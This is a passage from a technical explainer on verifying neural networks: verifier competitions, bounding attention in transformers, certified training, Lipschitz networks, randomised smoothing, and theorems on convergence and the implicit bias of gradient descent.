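The 2026 competition also introduced a richer specification language, which can directly express properties that involve several runs of the same network, such as fairness between two loan applicants. The old format couldn't, so people had to build the comparison into the network itself.

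### Why the parameter count is a poor guide

Network size alone does not explain how many questions a verifier can settle. In the 2025 competition, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about the largest network, VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It settled only 125 of 200 questions about two vision transformers, which have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

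The questions about VGGNet16 are whether changes to certain pixels can alter the label it gives an image. Each image has 150,528 numbers, and the changes range from a single pixel to the whole image. If only one pixel may change, and only a little, nearly every unit in the network keeps its sign. Only the few remaining units have to be split into cases, so the network's 138 million parameters slow each calculation without adding many cases.

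For the vision transformers, every pixel may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The networks have two and three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. They contain attention layers, which are much harder to bound than ReLU layers. The proposers had removed every question that a simple attack could refute or a CROWN-like method could prove, so the 200 that remained were hard. A fair comparison between the two kinds of network would require selecting the questions in the same way and allowing the same pixel changes.

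The ReluSplitter benchmark contains rewritten versions of networks that compute exactly the same functions as the originals but have more undecided units. The rewriting doesn't change whether a property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove or disprove. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the questions in this benchmark, and nnenum, which had settled every question about the collision-avoidance networks, settled only 11%. The difficulty therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on what the function is. Developers can use this to train networks that are easy to verify.

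### What blocks proofs about language models

Language models are transformers, and their attention layers cause the first difficulty. For each word, an attention layer gives every earlier word a score, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information the words carry. The function that turns scores into weights is called softmax:

weight of word j = exp(scoreⱼ) / (exp(score₁) + … + exp(scoreₖ))

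A ReLU unit becomes linear once its input range is split at zero, but softmax stays nonlinear however many times its input range is split. In attention, softmax also makes each word's weight depend on every word's score, because raising one score lowers all the other weights. The scores are hard to bound too, since each is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input.

Bounding each weight separately loses precision here. Suppose three words carry the values 0, 1 and 4, and exp(score) is known only to be between 1 and 2 for each word. The verifier has to find the smallest possible weighted average. Each weight is at least 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 1/5, so separate bounds give a lower bound of 1/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 4 = 1 on the average. The true minimum is higher, because the three weights can't all be at their smallest at once.

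Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the exact minimum is easy to find. It always occurs with each score at one end of its range, and the words with the smallest values take the upper end. After sorting the words by value, we only have to decide where to switch from upper to lower. In the example, there are four possible places:

- no word at the upper end: (0 + 1 + 4)/3 ≈ 1.67
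- the first word: (0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.25
- the first two words: (0 + 2 + 4)/5 = 1.2
- all three words: (0 + 2 + 8)/6 ≈ 1.67

The minimum is 1.2. For K words, the method compares K + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method that uses only the range of each score can do better. Further progress requires other information, such as which scores rise and fall together.

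They tested the method on small attention models that classify images of handwritten digits. For a model that only separates 0 from 1, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that came with a proof rose from 20.3% under CROWN to 77.8%. For a model that separates all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. That is a large relative improvement, but a proof for about one image in a hundred isn't much use, and telling ten digits apart is very easy compared with what current language models do.

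The second difficulty is size. A network's parameter count is a poor guide to the number of cases, but it does affect how much memory a verifier needs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights. The weights took up 4 gigabytes, and the calculation needed almost 27. They then tried two ways of dividing the work between two processors. The first halved the memory but had to use interval bounds in some places, and it quickly lost precision as depth increased. Its lower bound was looser than the single-processor one by less than a millionth for a two-layer network, 5.6 for four layers and 792 for six. The six-layer bound is still true, but a bound that loose will hardly ever prove anything. The second method kept the bounds identical and saved 34% to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. When they added branch-and-bound, the slopes that α-CROWN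 adjusts for each unit took up most of the memory.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only query a model may need to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and inputs of ten words, that is about 10⁴⁷ queries. They propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a finite number of states that reads text one symbol at a time. Researchers have known for decades how to compare such machines and check their properties.

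Agarwal and colleagues' method builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to some length. Each entry is the model's output for the beginning followed by the ending. If every row is a combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the model exactly up to that length. Otherwise, the automaton approximates the model with a bounded error. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table has 2.5 billion rows for two-word beginnings alone. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with length, and they have not tried the method on a real transformer.

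The proof covers a one-layer transformer, and one step needs correcting. To show that a recurrent network can compute attention, the proof keeps a running average and then divides it by the total weight, even though the average already includes that division. For a one-word text, the result is wrong unless the word's score is zero. Removing the last division fixes the step. The rest of the method still works because the table needs only the model's outputs.

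The third difficulty is that nobody has written the specification. Claims B and C depend on what counts as a wrong answer or an authorised action, and better bounds don't define either one. The safeNLP benchmark shows how researchers work around the problem. They took questions that people might ask a chatbot, such as whether it is a robot, and generated many variants of each with the same meaning. A language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then drew the smallest box around each question's variants and checked whether a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

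α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions, with 433 proofs and 647 refutations. The proofs concern the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters. They don't cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new way of phrasing the question might land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Conversely, many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence at all, so a refutation might describe a question that nobody could ever type.

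### Shorter proofs from an understood mechanism

The methods so far treat a network as a large calculation and don't use any explanation of how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried using such an explanation to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on each one's accuracy.

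If there are 64 possible numbers and the list has four places, there are about 16.8 million lists. One way to prove how accurate the model is is to run it on every list, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. Another way starts from a description of the mechanism: roughly, the model gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into its answer. The next step is to calculate the most attention a smaller number could take away from the largest one, and how far that could distort the answer. This requires comparing numbers only in pairs or threes, and there are 262,144 ordered triples.

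The shorter proof gives a weaker bound because it combines the worst case for attention with the worst case for the answer, and the two may not occur in the same list. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and that bounds were tighter when that understanding was more accurate. The main obstacle was noise, meaning many small, patternless deviations from the mechanism. A short proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst direction.

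This approach is probably the most promising route to proofs about larger transformers, since it doesn't require checking exponentially many cases. But someone has to find the mechanism first, which is feasible for a model that picks the largest of four numbers. The mechanisms of large language models are still mostly unknown.

### How a proof can mislead

A verifier is software and can contain bugs. False proofs are hard to catch in the competition because usually nobody knows the right answer, so some benchmarks use questions whose answers the organisers know in advance. In SoundnessBench, all 50 questions have a hidden counterexample, so "proved" is always wrong. In 2025, NeuralSAT returned "proved" 12 times and CORA 18 times. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers had designed the benchmark.

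Under the strict rule, those 30 false proofs earned points. Something similar happened on CIFAR-100, where NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 refutations. The benchmark has only 200 questions, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 of them, and both got the points. Under the lenient rule, exactly 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

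Some answers labelled "proved" are not meant as strict proofs. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near those with the most extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Under the lenient rule, 437 of its answers in the main track were wrong. NNV also includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Someone who reads "verified" in a product description needs to find out which kind of method was used.

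One remedy is to have verifiers output proofs that a much simpler program can check. If the checker is correct, it will reject any invalid proof caused by a bug in the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

The strict rule and the lenient one differ because of rounding. Most proofs are about exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the format can hold is 16,777,218. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add long sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a specification on one machine but not on another.

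A proof about exact numbers can thus be correct and still not hold for the program that runs on an aircraft. The verifier also rounds, which can introduce errors into the bounds it computes. The theorems in *Vertex-Softmax*, for example, hold for exact arithmetic, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi computed their main results with ordinary rounding. Verifiers can guard against this by always rounding a bound in the safe direction, and PyRAT's developers report that it is sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. Someone who relies on a proof should ask for a margin well above the rounding error, or for a proof about the rounded arithmetic that the machine uses.

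Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly inside the allowed region. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted it gets full points, but the result doesn't count against verifiers that answered "proved". Two opposite answers can therefore both earn points, and the organisers accept that no verdict on such borderline cases holds on every machine.

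The most basic way a proof can mislead is by proving the wrong thing. In one competition benchmark, a network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, and the goal is to check that the car really appears at that distance. No formula can measure this from the pixels, so the benchmark uses a second trained network to estimate the distance. α,β-CROWN settled all 21 questions, nine of them with proofs. Each proof shows that the estimate stays close to the requested distance, which means only that the two networks agree. If both learned the same mistake, the proof would still be valid even though the car was at the wrong distance.

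## Building a guarantee into the architecture or the training

A developer who knows beforehand which property a network must have can plan for it instead of relying on a verifier to prove it after ordinary training. Some architectures have the property for every setting of the weights. Changing the loss can steer training towards weights that a verifier can handle. The developer can also leave the network unchanged, run it on many noisy copies of each input, and use the most common answer.

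### Outputs that rise with an input or stay in a range

Suppose a bank wants a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. It can use a network with no negative weights and an activation function (the function a layer applies to its sums) that never decreases, such as ReLU. When income rises, no sum in the first layer can fall, because income enters each sum with a weight of at least zero. The activation function never decreases, so the layer's outputs can't fall either. Those outputs are the next layer's inputs, so the same reasoning applies to every layer up to the score. The property doesn't depend on the training data, so it holds even if the data contain thousands of applicants with higher incomes and lower scores.

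Ordinary gradient training would push some weights below zero. To prevent this, the program can store an unconstrained number v for each weight and use v² as the weight. Gradient descent can then move v anywhere without making the weight negative. Keeping the weights nonnegative makes the network less flexible. With ReLU, the score can get steeper as income rises, but it can never level off. Adding units that compute the smaller of z and 0, which also never decreases as z rises, removes this limit.

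An even simpler method is a clamp, which replaces any output above a maximum with the maximum and any output below a minimum with the minimum. A steering network clamped at 10 degrees, for example, can't output a turn of 11 degrees.

A similar trick builds in claim A. Whenever the five inputs lie in the region that the claim covers, the program replaces s₁, the score for "clear of conflict", with the larger of s₁ and s₂ + 1. "Clear of conflict" then never has the lowest score in that region, whatever the weights are. This takes one line of code, while Katz and colleagues needed 42 proofs. But the line doesn't improve the remaining advice, which may change abruptly at 1,801 feet, where the line no longer applies. A proof about the unmodified network is better evidence that training produced something sensible in the region.

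### Limits on how fast the output can change

A function is L-Lipschitz if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L × d. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known L, explains how limits on single layers combine into a limit on the whole network.

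In a layer f(Ax + b), adding b doesn't change the distance between two inputs, because it shifts both equally. Multiplying by the matrix A stretches distances by at most a factor called its spectral norm, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The layer's L is therefore at most the norm of A, and the network's L is at most the product of these norms. For ten layers, this limit is 1 if every norm is 1, and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, if every norm is 3.

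To keep the norm at 1, developers can again train free parameters and compute the weights from them. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the free parameter could be an angle, and A would be the table that rotates the plane by that angle. Rotation preserves distances, so the limit holds whatever angle gradient descent reaches. Larger layers use orthogonal tables, which generalise rotations and reflections to more dimensions. It is easier to add a penalty to the loss for departing from orthogonality, but Brau and colleagues point out that the weights then end up only close to orthogonal, so the limit is no longer strict.

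For a classifier, a known Lipschitz constant L gives a radius around an input within which the label can't change. Suppose L is 1, the highest score is 3.0 and the next is 2.3. If the input changes by d, the gap between the two scores shrinks by at most √2 × d, which happens when the higher score falls and the lower one rises by the same amount. The gap of 0.7 therefore can't close within a distance of 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Calculating this radius takes a single run of the network, with no splitting into cases.

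A large gap is weak evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph. The ordinary network has a gap of 10.2, but changing the photograph by about 0.07 reduces the gap to zero. The network with limited norms has a certified radius of about 0.24.

Even with L limited, the radii may be too small to be useful because the gaps may be tiny. Developers therefore also choose a loss that rewards large gaps. This choice can greatly change a network's certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), a norm-limited network trained for ordinary accuracy classified 85% of images correctly but had a certified accuracy of 0%. Another, trained for robustness, classified 71%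 correctly and had a certified accuracy of 47%.

The method doesn't carry over easily to language models. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so no finite L covers all inputs. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that do have a finite L, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those achieved for convolutional networks, an older design for images.

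The certificate also depends on the program that calculates it. Some programs estimate the norm with a method that approaches the true value from below, so if they stop early, L is too small and the radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check of one published certifier that found exploitable errors. In a demonstration, the certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits, at a radius within which attacks could change the model's answers.

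### Training on an upper bound

Certified training changes the loss and can leave the architecture unchanged. For each training image, the developer specifies the allowed changes, for example up to 2/255 in each pixel value. The worst-case loss is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. It is usually too hard to calculate exactly, but interval bounds, which the previous section used to check a trained network, give an upper limit on it.

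Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a score of 2.5 and the wrong one a score of 1 on the unaltered image. The usual loss for such classifiers is ln(1 + e^(wrong − right)), which is about 0.20 here. Suppose also that the interval bounds show that, over all allowed changes, the right score stays between 1 and 4 and the wrong one between 0 and 2. The program puts the right class's lower bound, 1, and the wrong class's upper bound, 2, into the formula and gets about 1.31. The true worst-case loss can't be higher. The bounds depend on the weights through additions, multiplications and comparisons, so this number has a gradient, and training can lower it like any other loss, which pushes the two intervals apart.

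Training with tighter bounds tends to work less well. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training with linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, although the linear bounds are tighter. One proposed explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

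Training only on interval bounds also has a drawback, since it costs a lot of ordinary accuracy. The best recent methods therefore mix two losses:

(1 − α) × loss under an attack + α × interval bound

The attack searches for a harmful change and may miss the worst one, so its loss is at most the true worst-case loss, while the interval bound is at least that. The mixture could be above or below the true worst-case loss, so it does not prove a bound on it. In AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, the attack part also rewards agreement with a teacher network they had trained to resist attacks. They tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on one image set. Lowering α improved ordinary accuracy throughout that range, but it improved certified accuracy only up to a point, after which certified accuracy collapsed.

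For this reason, a network produced by certified training still has to go through a verifier. Even a loss that used only the upper bound would be an average over training images, and a low average doesn't prove anything about a particular new image. The training makes verification feasible. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the teacher network withstood a strong collection of attacks on 72.4% of test images, but the verifier α,β-CROWN couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten, with 1,000 seconds for each. For the student network, which had the same layout, the verifier proved robustness on 65.1% of images.

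The loss can target other properties if they are written as formulas. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) translates a logical specification into a penalty and searches near each training example for the input that violates it most. One specification, for pictures of clothes, is stricter about confusing footwear with clothing than about confusing items within either group. After training, a verifier proved this specification for 97.4% of test cases, against 31.0% for the best competing penalty. For ordinary robustness on the same pictures, the figure was only 23.2%. The search can miss the worst violation, so the penalty isn't an upper bound on it, and the proofs again come entirely from the verifier.

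### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a network's weights. To classify an image, a program makes many copies of it, adds random noise drawn from a bell curve to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all the copies and returns the most common answer. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to it rather than to the underlying network.

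Let σ be the noise level, that is, the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer. The smoothed classifier's answer then can't change within this distance:

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.32. If p is 0.5 or less, the formula gives no positive radius and the program abstains.

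The formula comes from working out how far the image can move before the top answer loses its majority. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud, which may carry some copies into the region where the network gives another answer. By a classical result in statistics, the top answer loses its share fastest if the boundary of that region is flat and at right angles to the movement. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from the image, the share of the cloud on the near side is Φ(r/σ). Setting this equal to p gives r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). The top answer keeps its majority until the image has moved by r, when the boundary runs through the middle of the cloud and the share is one half. With any other boundary, the image would have to move at least as far.

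Brau and colleagues show that the smoothing guarantee is a form of Lipschitz guarantee. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed classifier's probabilities gives a 1/σ-Lipschitz function, however sharply the original network's outputs change. This makes smoothing attractive for large models with attention layers, whose own Lipschitz constant is unbounded.

The true probability is unknown, so the program estimates it from a sample and calculates a lower bound at a chosen confidence level, often 99.9%. At 99.9%, the bound is too high in at most one run in 1,000, and the radius can be wrong only in those runs. The sample size limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, the bound on p is about 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 0.80.

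Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), who developed a competing method, argue in *LipNeXt* that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that thousands of runs per image take too much computation. But the certifier with exploitable errors shows that a certificate without sampling can also be wrong. The objection about computation is harder to answer, since most tests of smoothing cover at most 1,000 images, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified only 250.

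The network also has to handle noise, so developers must either train it on noisy images or put a denoiser, a model that removes noise, in front of it (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). Image-generating diffusion models are good denoisers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than smoothing with diffusion models but has lower certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

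### What certification costs in accuracy

The results below come from methods whose certificates don't depend on sampling. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of photographs, CIFAR-100 has 100, Tiny ImageNet has 200 and ImageNet has 1,000. "Total" means a limit on the distance between the original and altered images, and "each" means a limit on how much each number in the image can change. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. LipNeXt is the norm-limited network of Hu and colleagues. BRONet, its main predecessor, comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

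| Image set | Allowed change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 total | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 total | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 total | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 total | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 total | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 total | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% |
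| ImageNet | 1 total | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 each | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 each | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 each | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 each | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The allowed changes are very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a total change of 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by less than one of the 255 steps in an image file. SortNet, an older network, limits L by design. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the unquestioned leaders for changes of 8/255.

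Melis and colleagues give the fairest measure of how much accuracy certification loses, because their student and teacher networks share an architecture. Certification lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by 19.9 at 8/255 and by 6.7 on Tiny ImageNet. Training the teachers to resist attacks usually lowers accuracy too, so the gap to a plain network is probably larger. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt network reaches 57.0% accuracy, while the uncertified classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* started from reaches 88.6%.

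Larger networks and more training data improve certified accuracy, but the gains are small. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their ImageNet network from one to two billion parameters, certified accuracy rose from 21.1% to 22.4% for a total change to the image of up to 1. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

### Overlapping classes

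Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the fact that some images are ambiguous. A blurred animal seen from behind might be a cat or a dog, so even the best possible classifier gets some of these images wrong. Requiring robustness increases the error, because the classifier must then give an image and all its close neighbors the same label, even when some of those neighbors belong to another class.

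Requiring robustness can limit certified accuracy even when the classes don't overlap. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, everything below 1 is a cat and everything above is a dog. A classifier that switches at 1 is always right. But if an input may change by up to 0.1, no input between 0.9 and 1.1 is robust, so certified accuracy can't exceed 90%. Moving the switching point slightly doesn't help, because the 0.2-wide strip of non-robust inputs moves with it.

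For CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate a cap of 67.49% on the robust accuracy of any classifier, just above AD-CERT's 65.1%. The general argument is sound, but I would not rely much on that number. Calculating it requires knowing how densely each class fills a space of 3,072 dimensions, which they estimated by smoothing out a finite set of images. Melis and colleagues' teacher withstood attacks on 72.4% of images at the same 2/255. If the cap is right, then for about one image in twenty, some change fools the teacher even though strong attacks found none. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the cap is too low. LipNeXt's 81.7% is for a different set of allowed changes, so it can't show whether the cap is right.

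### Which of the three claims this can serve

All of these methods work well for Claim A because it is already a set of conditions on numbers. Besides adding the extra line of code, a developer can penalize violations in the loss and run a verifier afterwards.

This approach doesn't suit Claim B, because nobody has a formula for a correct answer. A developer could try to certify that small changes to a question leave the answer the same, and Brau and colleagues describe work that measures such changes in text by the number of edits. But such a certificate can hold for a wrong answer as well as a right one. Some small edits should also change the answer. For example, changing "safe" to "unsafe" in "Is it safe to take this with alcohol?" adds only two letters but should reverse the answer.

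All these methods require a property that someone wrote down before training. In claim C, the user sets the scope after training, when she makes her request, and the next user sets a different one. A developer can build in a fixed rule, such as never deleting anything, but this also stops the agent when a user has asked it to delete something.

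## What theory guarantees about a training run

A verifier examines a network after training, but researchers have also proved theorems about training itself. These apply to whatever weights a run produces, as long as the run meets their assumptions. Some put an upper bound on the loss after a given number of steps. Others identify which function training will find when many have the same loss.

### Two weights and one example

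Suppose we train the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2, using squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1.

On this example, the model's error is e = w₁ + w₂ − 2. The loss is e², so the gradient is 2e for each weight, and a step subtracts 0.2e from both. Their sum falls by 0.4e, which leaves an error of 0.6e. If both weights start at 0, the error goes from −2 to −1.2 and then to −0.72, and after 15 steps its magnitude is below 0.001. For any starting weights, the error after t steps is 0.6ᵗ times the initial error. This is a convergence guarantee, and it can be proved without running the program.

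For any bowl-shaped quadratic loss, gradient descent converges if the step size η is below 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the loss's curvature in its most strongly curved direction. The sharpness here is 4, so the limit is 0.5. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4η. At η = 0.6 that factor is −1.4, so the error switches sign and grows by 40% with every step.

As with the model wx + b in the first section, many pairs of weights give zero loss, and training moves both weights by equal amounts. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore never changes, so training from (0, 0) leads to (1, 1) and training from (2, −1) leads to (2.5, −0.5). For the input (1, 0), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.5. The convergence guarantee holds for both runs, so we can't use it to predict which output we will get.

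### Which solution training finds

The implicit bias of a training algorithm is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. In the example, gradient descent goes to the solution closest to the starting weights. If the weights start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The norm is about 1.41 for (1, 1) and about 2.55 for (2.5, −0.5). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that the same holds for squared loss whenever the data do not uniquely determine the weights of a linear model.

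Their own theorem is about classifiers. Suppose the two-weight model answers "yes" when f is positive and "no" when it is negative, and the right answer for (1, 1) is "yes". The usual classifier loss, here ln(1 + e^(−f)), gets smaller as f grows but never reaches zero, so training raises both weights forever. Weights that start at (2, −1) stay 3 apart as they grow, passing through 6.5 and 3.5 and later 51.5 and 48.5. But the classifier's answers depend on the ratio of the weights, which approaches 1 from every starting point.

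Soudry and colleagues proved a general version of this. If some linear classifier labels all the training data correctly, and the step size is below a certain limit, gradient descent on such a loss approaches the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between its boundary and the nearest training example. As the weights grow, the loss on each example shrinks exponentially, and the examples nearest the boundary soon contribute nearly all the gradient. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the largest margin as the counterpart of the smallest norm, since each picks out one solution among infinitely many. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that a large margin matters because it also gives a bound on the error over new data.

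The theorem describes a limit that a real run may never get near. In the example, the sum of the weights grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, taking about 110,000 steps to reach 10 and about 10⁴⁴ to reach 100. For the input (−1, 1.5), the limiting classifier outputs "yes", but the model being trained outputs "no" for the first 16 million steps, by which time the loss is about 0.0000003. With weights stored in the usual 32-bit format, the output would never change, because the updates become too small to alter the stored weights once their sum reaches about 13.

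The choice of optimiser also affects the result. Most large training runs use Adam or a variant of it, which scales each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved that Adam also maximises a margin in linear classification, but this margin depends on the size of the largest weight instead of the weights' Euclidean norm, so Adam generally produces a different classifier from the same data. Batch size can also change the classifier. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) tested Adam on ten random points in 50 dimensions. Adam reached the solution described above when every step used all ten points, but with one point per step it reached a different solution, closer to that of plain gradient descent.

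For deeper models, the outcome depends on how quickly the step size falls during training. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result about Adam to a class of deep networks if the step size falls fast enough, which for ten layers means faster than t^(−0.9) after t steps. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies the slower schedules common in practice. It proves that with ten layers and a step size that stays constant or falls more slowly than t^(−0.4), no single norm describes Adam's implicit bias in every run. The proof uses deep linear networks, which have no activation function between layers. On the same data, different starting weights can lead to different classifiers, as with the squared loss above.

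These results depend on a tiny constant that programmers add to the denominator in Adam's update to avoid dividing by zero. Gronich and Vardi set it to zero, as several others do. In earlier proofs that kept it, Adam has the same margin bias as plain gradient descent, because the gradients eventually become so small that the constant dominates the denominator.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a margin result for plain gradient descent on deep networks, including networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The result applies only once the training loss is already small. It shows only that the limit meets the first-order conditions for a largest margin, which a solution can meet without having the largest margin.

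### Very wide networks

The best-known convergence proofs for deep networks show that a wide enough network trains almost like the two-weight model. A training step on one input also changes the answers to other inputs, because they share the same weights. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (slope of f(x)) × (slope of f(x′))

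The slope for a weight is how fast the model's answer changes as that weight increases. In the two-weight model, the slopes are simply the inputs. The kernel is therefore 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 for the training input (1, 1) with itself, and 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 for (1, 0) with the training input. So the answer to (1, 0) always moves half as far as the answer to (1, 1). When training starts from weights (0, 0), the answer to (1, 1) goes from 0 to 2 and the answer to (1, 0) goes from 0 to 1. When it starts from (2, −1), the answer to (1, 1) goes from 1 to 2 and the answer to (1, 0) goes from 2 to 2.5. If the kernel stays fixed, we can calculate the trained model's answer to any input without training it.

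In an ordinary network, the slopes depend on the weights, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. They assume random starting weights drawn from a bell curve, a smooth activation function and infinitely small steps. They also scale down each unit's contribution as its layer gets wider. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) also lists "lazy training" as an assumption, meaning that the weights hardly move from their starting values. In the infinite-width theorem, though, the constant kernel follows from the width and the scaling.

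In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent with ordinary steps brings the training loss to zero in a finite network that is wide enough. With n training examples, an n × n table of kernel values replaces the single factor 0.6, and the loss falls to zero if the table shrinks every combination of errors. They showed that random starting weights give such a table and that a wide enough network keeps it nearly constant. For networks with residual connections, the required width grows like n⁴H², where H is the number of layers. With a million training images, n⁴ alone is 10²⁴ units per layer. The theorem covers only the training loss and doesn't require the labels to make sense, so it would also hold for a network that had memorised random labels.

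Because the kernel stays fixed, these proofs leave out much of feature learning, the process by which hidden units come to respond to useful patterns such as the outline of a wheel. Jacot and colleagues point out that each hidden unit's output changes less and less as the layers widen, though the small changes still add up. The network fits the data mostly by combining features it had at its random start. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, in this limit, pre-training a network is no better than starting from random weights for learning a later task. But pre-training does help language models with later tasks, which is why developers do it.

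Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, disputes the view that kernel models have performed worse than ordinary networks because they don't learn features. He argues that an infinitely wide network already contains every feature it needs and only has to select among them. In his experiments, kernel models did worse than ordinary networks even when he switched off the networks' feature learning, and an infinite-width model based on Adam closed the gap. These results are a good reason not to infer too much from the kernel models' poor scores, but they don't extend the convergence proofs to networks of realistic width.

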